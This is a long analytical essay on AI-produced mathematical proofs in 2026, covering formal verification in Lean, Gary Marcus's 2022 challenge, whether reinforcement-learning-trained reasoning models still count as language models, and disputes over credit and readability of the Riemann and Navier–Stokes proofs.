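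Finally, Lean itself might have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. Its developers fixed one in 2026. The communities therefore ran the Riemann proof through several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

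These checks make it extremely unlikely that the theorem is false, but they don't show that the argument in an accompanying paper is correct. That argument can contain a gap even if the theorem is true. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The certificate also doesn't record how anyone found the proof, so it doesn't show how much credit the language model deserves.

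### Marcus's challenge to Elon Musk

In 2022 Marcus made a prediction about formal proofs. Musk had just said that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Marcus replied with *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, in which he offered to bet $100,000 and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. Four concerned films, novels, cooking and programming. The last was to convert "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" from ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify. Marcus had ordered the list roughly from what most people find easy to what takes great expertise, so he meant this to be the most specialised task.

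The argument about hybrids can't rescue Marcus's prediction, because he wrote "AI", not "language models", and the task itself is to produce something for symbolic software to check.

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The work nearly failed early on, when dozens of agents lost track of what the others had done. According to 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a platform called Prove2Me solved this by arranging the theorems in a graph, so that each agent could see which ones still needed proofs. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how, two months later, 1,000 agents running a newer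 model reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me.

Buzzard, who had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise part of the same theorem, compiled the proof and ran the comparison tool on it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the proof faithfully follows the early literature and adds essentially no new mathematics. This counts in favour of Marcus's prediction, because the task was to convert an existing proof.

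The classification of finite simple groups was an even larger job. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents couldn't just translate the published proof, because it had faults. Most were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The worst affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

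Two famous theorems may not show that AI can convert "arbitrary" proofs, because the companies chose them and mathematicians had spent decades explaining both. An obscure paper that leaves out steps experts already know might be harder to convert, page for page. But few proofs in the literature are nearly as long or as difficult as these two.

Less famous mathematics also provides evidence. In November, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers all of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, which collects hard theorems that mostly have known proofs, lists 264 solutions by Axiom's system. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Buzzard said he probably wouldn't have believed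 this in 2024.

A sensible reading of "arbitrary" is that AI should be able to convert almost any correct proof that a judge might pick. If the word meant every published proof, the prediction could never fail, because some published proofs are wrong and Lean would reject a faithful translation of them. Marcus used a practical standard in a later bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They count a task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem may have cost more than that, and Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had outspent his grant. An ordinary paper should cost far less.

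Experts now argue about whether to formalise all of mathematics, which suggests that they no longer see Marcus's task as out of reach. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) object to calls to do this as fast as possible, because careless work could do lasting damage. But they describe AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally", and are sympathetic to the project if people do it well.

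The prediction has therefore failed on a reasonable reading, more than two years before 2029, though a random sample of published proofs would be a better test than a company's selection. Marcus would not necessarily have lost the bet, because Musk would have needed AI to manage at least three of the five tasks, and in 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system would have to do all three. Musk hadn't replied a week after the offer.

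## Does a model trained by reinforcement learning still count as a language model?

Even when a model uses no outside software, critics can defend the old claim by arguing that a model trained by reinforcement learning is no longer a language model. Since OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, most leading models have learned partly through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A reasoning model's gold medal refutes the claim if "language model" meant any network that writes text one token at a time, but not if it meant a network trained only to predict text.

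### What the training changes

R1-Zero's training raised the probability of solutions that passed a program's check. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps. In each step, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions.

Rewards alone could push a model towards strange text that happens to pass the check, so developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In simplified form, the training tries to maximise

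J = E[r] − β · D

where E[r] is the average reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D measures the drift:

D = E[log(P_new / P_start)]

P_new and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the same solution, and the average is over solutions the current model writes. If each of those solutions is now 1,000 times as probable as it was at the start, D is about 6.9. R1-Zero's β was 0.001, so the penalty would be about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. DeepSeek also replaced the starting model in the formula with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from its original starting point but did not limit the total drift.

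| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Transformer | The same |
| Output | One token at a time | The same |
| Starting weights | Random | The pretrained weights |
| Goal | Predict the next token | Write solutions that pass a check |
| Training text | Mostly written by people | Written by the model itself |
| Working before an answer | Often short | Grows to thousands of tokens |

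Some methods fall between next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. In rejection fine-tuning, developers have a model write many solutions, discard the wrong ones and train it to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining. In distillation, a small model learns in the same way from solutions written by a stronger one. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models from R1's solutions. Anyone who defines a language model purely by its training goal has to include these small models, even though R1 itself learned from rewards.

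### Where the critics drew the line

Yann LeCun's target has stayed much the same. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* shows him discussing "autoregressive LLMs" before o1 came out. The term covers any model that writes token by token, so it includes reasoning models. dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* records one of his objections, that the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A reasoning model can get around this by writing more tokens before it answers, but LeCun considers that very inefficient. In December 2025, *EP20* quoted him dismissing "new tweaks on RL" along with the rest of the language-model approach to superintelligence.

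Reasoning models are language models by LeCun's own definition, which he has kept, so their results count against his 2024 claim that language models are no good at mathematics. He now seems to accept this. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics in his criticism of language models, because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" in those fields. (Gamble's fund has invested in AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to build an alternative to language models.)

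François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, drew the line between o1 and the models before it. In February 2024 he wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that memorisation works as long as "you don't need to adapt to novelty". That August he argued in a talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, that apparent progress on the models' weaknesses came from brittle fixes. Four months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, where GPT-4o had reached 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", and that scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 would not have been enough.

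Chollet suspected that o3 searches through many chains of thought while a second model evaluates them, though he called this speculation. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o1 and o3 might be "just the forward passes from one language model", meaning ordinary token-by-token output (Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*). Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, also described them as "just" large language models with reinforcement learning added, and attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of that training (The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*).

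Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist known for testing whether language models can plan, puts systems like o1 in a separate category, "large reasoning models". Under this division, a success by a large reasoning model doesn't automatically count against a claim about language models.

Gary Marcus has often argued against pure scaling, the idea that bigger networks and more text would be enough. Reasoning models don't refute that argument, because they needed a different kind of training. But Marcus hasn't always distinguished reasoning models from language models. Apple's puzzle tests were mainly of reasoning models, yet in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* he called the results "pretty devastating to LLMs". He has also counted o3 as a success for hybrids. Both statements can be right if tools make the difference, since the models in Apple's tests had none. Still, it isn't fair for a critic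 to count the same model as a language model only when it fails.

The programmer who blogs as antirez accused critics of changing the terminology to avoid admitting a mistake. In a post from early 2025, antirez pointed out that R1 is an ordinary next-token network with no explicit symbolic reasoning, and concluded that "Reasoning models are just LLMs". The post is right about the network, but it doesn't answer critics whose claim was about training on text alone, such as Bender and Koller, who had already exempted other kinds of training in 2020.

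### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

antirez also argued that pretraining must already teach models much of what they need for reasoning, because rewards alone had improved R1-Zero so much and another project had needed only about 1,000 examples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving pretrained models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of being right, then

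pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2% of single attempts (p = 0.02), its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (k = 100) is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Suppose a test has two such problems, and training raises p to 0.5 on one and lowers it to 0 on the other. The average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 25%, but pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found a much milder version of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table gives its scores on MATH-500 and on Omni-MATH problems kept out of training.

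| Training steps | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 75.4% | 96.0% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. Distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

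With this many attempts, a model could get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times, the most allowed, would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases.

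One of the solutions they published as correct is less convincing than it looks. In a town of 900 people, everyone owns a bag of candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Exactly two of these things belong to each of 437 people, and exactly three to each of 234. How many people own all four? Adding up the four totals gives 2,024, so

2,024 = 900 + 437 + 2 × 234 + 3x

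and x = 73. The pretrained model used the right equation and answered 73, but it wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 805 instead of 905 for 437 + 468. The two mistakes cancelled out.

In an earlier line, the same model had calculated a negative number of residents, rejected it as impossible and started again. DeepSeek had reported that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent during R1-Zero's training, as the model increasingly rechecked its work. Models evidently do some of this self-checking before any reinforcement learning.

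People often cite the study by Yue and colleagues as a criticism of reinforcement learning, but it is also a problem for critics of text prediction. If a model that had only been pretrained could solve most of these problems in 256 attempts, it had already learned a good deal of mathematics from text prediction, though it could not use it reliably. Lucky guesses and problems seen in pretraining may account for some of the 96.2%, but probably not most of it.

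The longest run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake the pretrained model. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which longer training produced solutions to problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with many attempts. They also found in their own experiment that new strategies can appear late in training.

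The researchers pretrained a small network on a made-up language with rules such as "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". They trained it to make one replacement at a time, so it would turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step of the harder problems. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned shortcuts such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single replacements from around 12,500.

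Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried a similar task, simplifying logic circuits, with the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to work through step by step, with 16 attempts at each. Before the training, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. But these problems were hard because of the token limit, and the original model might have solved many of them with a higher one. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can combine familiar steps into new methods. It doesn't show that the training can supply the steps themselves, and networks that had seen few chains of replacements in pretraining never reliably learned the shortcuts.

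Training on single steps also doesn't automatically carry over to long chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that single-step training brought only marginal gains on chained tasks, because one early error can make every later step wrong. Training on the chains themselves worked better.

The two sides may have been testing different kinds of problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) (2025) pretrained a small network on artificial problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. It did help with longer problems when the problems used for reinforcement learning had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what pretraining had covered. Web text covers competition mathematics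 well, so Yue and colleagues may have been testing problems on which reinforcement learning could add little new ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled solutions are wrong, because every reward then equals the average and no solution gets a positive or negative score. With 16 attempts, this happens 72% of the time if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and 99.8% of the time if the chance is 0.01%. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by half a point. When the researchers trained the models on a teacher's solutions to a few very hard problems before reinforcement learning, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above its starting value, but the new ideas may have come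 from the teacher.

Another approach is to reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised a small model's rate of producing a target behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, after all-or-nothing rewards had failed. The paper treats this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour. But a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so measured by pass@256, the model mostly had the ability before this training.

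Much of this dispute is about degree. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a million to one in two, that is a new ability for anyone who uses the model, even though enough attempts would have produced the proof before. On ordinary competition problems, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability. On problems slightly beyond what the model learned in pretraining, it seems able to create new ability. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the models behind the proofs of autumn 2026.

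### Three readings of "language model"

- Narrow: a network trained only to predict existing text.
- Middle: any network that writes one token at a time, however developers trained it, working without outside software.
- Broad: such a network together with its tools, proof checkers and other agents.

The first prediction in the table is Bender and Koller's, and the other two are invented examples.

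| Prediction | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model can't complete "three plus five equals" | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| No language model will reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Held | Failed | Failed |
| No language model will solve a Millennium Prize Problem before December 2026 | Held | Undecided | Failed |

The arithmetic claim is false on every reading, because GPT-3 disproved it with pretraining alone. The Olympiad prediction holds only on the narrow reading, because the models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 were reasoning models. The Millennium prediction fails on the broad reading because of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. It is undecided on the middle reading, because the public accounts don't settle whether the agents used code or Lean during their search.

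Which column applies should depend on how the original claim was worded. Bender and Koller explicitly chose the narrow reading. LeCun's talk of autoregressive models fits the middle one, and Chollet's remarks about scaling up the methods of 2019 to 2023 are closer to the narrow one. When critics didn't define the term, their examples are the best guide. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train ChatGPT, so a critic who called ChatGPT a language model in 2023 wasn't using the narrow definition. That critic could reply that reinforcement learning with a checker is different because it rewards correct answers rather than answers people like. The difference is real, but it doesn't make ChatGPT a pure text predictor.

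## How much of the work was human, and does an unreadable proof count?

Some sceptics accept the results of autumn 2026 but still deny that AI did serious mathematics. They argue that people supplied the important ideas, or that a proof nobody understands isn't worth much as mathematics.

### Who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Alpöge gives Claude much of the credit. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting and says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The table follows Alpöge's account.

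| Contribution | Source |
|---|---|
| An argument resembling Stepanov's, but without multiplicity | OpenAI's October release |
| Noticing the resemblance | Alpöge |
| Choosing a simpler problem to imitate | Alpöge |
| A construction that behaved like a multiplicity of 2 | Alpöge and Claude together |
| Chains of about √X theta lifts | Claude |
| Technical work in the later steps | Mostly Claude |

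Alpöge admits he has little mastery of the mathematics behind the later steps, so he can't have guided Claude through them in much detail. He works for Anthropic, which benefits from praise of Claude, but he also gave away credit for the most famous result of his career.

Marcus gives more weight to the human contribution. As far as he could tell, current AI couldn't have found the proof on its own, because the proof took extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, not just a prompt saying "Solve Riemann".

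The closest thing to a test of this took place in August. According to Anthropic, Claude's result that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line was an unintended by-product of a request to settle the whole hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other agents vet its approaches, while the people involved did little more than tell it to "keep going". With almost no guidance, Claude made a large advance but didn't prove the hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to a full proof, and the November proof took a different route.

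This supports Marcus, but one failed attempt in August doesn't show what a model could have done alone in November. The Riemann case also may not be typical, because most of the October results came from a single prompt. Those results included the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, though it's unclear whether that one took more than one prompt.

A better test would be to give the problem many times, without internet access or a mathematician's guidance, to a model trained before 20 November, since newer models may have trained on the published proof. Until someone runs such a test, Marcus's conclusion is plausible but unproved. It seems at least as likely that Alpöge needed Claude. Much of the proof lay outside his expertise, and he probably couldn't have found it in six weeks without Claude's help.

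### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In September the dispute was over which people deserved credit, as well as how much the AI had done. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked privately for about a year on singularities in fluids, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives each side's dates. By Buckmaster's account, the pair got their main results on 15 August and verified the first proof in Lean a week later. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that its agents reached the Navier–Stokes result on 5 September.

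Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from the pair's work. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data but didn't answer the question about training. Buckmaster did not claim to know that OpenAI had used their data. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge left off a possible joint paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. The participants give different accounts of these private conversations.

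OpenAI denied seeing any of the pair's work before they released it, and said it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck's statement that the model had solved the related Euler problem by totally different means, but notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the approaches looked different once he could see the pair's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

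The similarity could have an innocent explanation, since both groups built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster found this hard to believe because he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. He also says OpenAI first told him that its model was given only the problem statement, but it later emerged that a team had tried several approaches and started the model on easier problems. If so, people guided the model more than OpenAI's first description suggested.

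Willison also suggests that a rumour of a solution may be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars looking for one. He calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote, across all the problems they tried, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to make the attempt that week, though it didn't contain a proof.

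The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and said it followed a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society pointed out that OpenAI is the paper's author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and models worked together. It also worried that outside mathematicians couldn't use the model. The next day, 25 Fields medallists warned that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

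Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on language models, so neither side's account implies that the models did only routine work. The dispute matters more for claims that AI solved the problem independently.

The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Leaving out that work makes the model look more independent than it was. The committee found, too, that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so it had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. People had therefore supplied both the earlier theory and a precise standard for success.

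### Does a proof have to give insight?

The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained a comment. Alpöge explained that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable "slop", but three days later he called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge admitting that he made it long on purpose and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Marcus had cited the larger number as evidence that the proof was "hardly elegant", which may still be true, but the page count is poor evidence for it.

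In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that length isn't the main problem. Historically, proving a new theorem required someone to grasp the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and use them elsewhere. A reader could also, in principle, check the whole argument without trusting anyone.

De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs leave gaps and often contain small mistakes. The usual defence is that someone could expand a good proof into a complete formal one, which makes ordinary proofs look like approximations to a formal ideal. They think the large number of AI-written formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal. In their view, people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. The Riemann proof didn't allow this when it came out. Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't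 even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

The opposing argument is that a checked proof establishes that the theorem is true, even if no one can read it. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the result within a day. Douglas and colleagues likewise say that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid, while people have to check that it proves the right theorem.

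A true theorem can be useful even if nobody understands its proof. For example, mathematicians showed decades ago that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a simple test can determine whether a number n is prime by trying every base up to

2(ln n)²

For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that means about 106,000 trials. The new proof covers the version of the hypothesis that this test needs, so the guarantee now holds unconditionally. The practical benefit is small, because computers already had other reliable tests for primes. Many other theorems had assumed the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now remove that assumption without understanding theta lifts.

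De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is also weaker than it first seems. Rubinstein started from the published files, ran the checks on servers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. Anyone who repeats this has to trust the checking software and the computer, but doesn't have to trust any mathematician's judgement of the argument. By contrast, nearly everyone who used the classification of finite simple groups had taken most of its 15,000 pages on trust, and Axiom's agents found 34 fairly serious faults in those pages.

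Their point about insight is much stronger. A certificate doesn't help anyone prove the next theorem unless they can extract a method from the code. Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, illustrates why correctness might not be necessary. The proof had a fatal gap, but Percy Heawood used its main technique in 1890 to prove that five colours are enough.

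Some AI proofs are readable, so the complaints about the Riemann files don't apply to them. Physics World describes one that solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem in less than a page, using a route that human mathematicians hadn't tried. Another, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, takes 18 pages.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began trying to shorten the Riemann proof almost immediately. One group found that deleting all the unused code would remove only about 8% of it, and their trimmed version never compiled. The group also found that the final argument is only 6.6% of the code. According to Jay, the rest builds the tools that argument needs, including a lot of established mathematics that had never been in Mathlib.

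The rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic was far more successful. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer. The original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. A longer edition of about 300,000 lines includes explanations and a guide for human readers.

Jay estimates that the compact code corresponds to a written argument of fewer than 1,300 pages, assuming that the original would fill 250,000. If the original would fill 60,000 pages instead, the estimate falls to about 310. Both estimates are crude, because compact code packs more into each line and people don't explain mathematics at a fixed number of lines per page.

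Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 smaller statements. It doesn't fully prove any of the 13, so the readable account still lacks the hardest part. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the code. Its maintainers separately checked that the hypothesis follows if the hard estimate is correct, so readers can concentrate on that estimate.

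Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak about the proof. The claim that nobody can read the proof is therefore less true than it was in November, though Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Terence Tao had argued that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

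### Deep Blue or Move 37?

Marcus uses the comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue to argue two separate points, that the success came from brute force and that it won't spread to other fields. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, also sees a similarity to Deep Blue in the way Claude searched.

But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about law. Marcus may still be right that the success won't extend to other fields, but that wouldn't make the mathematics less serious.

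"Brute force" is also an imprecise description. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million chess positions a second, while Claude's August search included 650 failed ideas. The November proof began with an analogy to an argument from 1969. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes look more like brute force, although they also followed a human strategy.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, the surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. That would fit if mathematicians can learn from the idea of using long chains of theta lifts, but it's too early to know whether they can.

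Language models may eventually need little human guidance in mathematics, as happened with programs in chess. For some years after Deep Blue's win, a person working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but programs later improved so much that the person added little. Mathematics may turn out differently because it involves choosing good problems, which isn't part of chess.

### Conditions set before and after

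In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) complains that such objections are part of a "neverending shell game". Sceptics say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, deny that they ever doubted it, and name something new that would change their minds. He recalls that in 2006 even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic.

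As Aaronson recalls it, that test didn't require that the AI work alone or that people understand the answer. But he is describing a general attitude from memory, and "solved by AIs" could mean that the AI worked without much help. The earlier statements in the table are worded more clearly.

| Statement | Human help | Insight or quality |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's challenge to Musk, 2022 | No condition | No condition |
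| LeCun's lecture, 2024 | No condition | No condition |
| Tao on FrontierMath, 2024 | AI without a capable person | No condition |
| Litt's bet, 2025 | No detailed guidance | Papers as good as those in the *Annals* |
| Litt's essay, February 2026 | Could a model ask the right question? | Could it invent a fruitful concept? |
| Tao on the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | People and AI working together | Probably new mathematics or a new connection |

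The last row comes from Zador, who reports that in March Tao expected a problem like this to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October, Tao said that the hypothesis was beyond AI's abilities and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge's role doesn't make that date any more accurate, because the forecast already allowed for human help. The March remark may have been partly right, since linking Stepanov's multiplicity to theta lifts could count as a new connection, though the proof doesn't seem to have needed a new type of mathematics.

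Litt and Tao had therefore set conditions about human help or new ideas before the Riemann proof appeared, so it's fair to hold AI to those conditions when scoring their predictions. Marcus remarked on Alpöge's guidance and the lack of new concepts only afterwards. His remarks are reasonable comments on the proof, but they can't be added as conditions to his 2022 challenge, which was only to convert existing proofs into a form that a computer can check.

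De Toffoli and Duede also wrote their essay afterwards, but the value they defend is much older. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that the point of mathematics is to help people understand it. Some mathematicians had already disliked the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem because it gave them so little insight, though they came to accept that the theorem was true.
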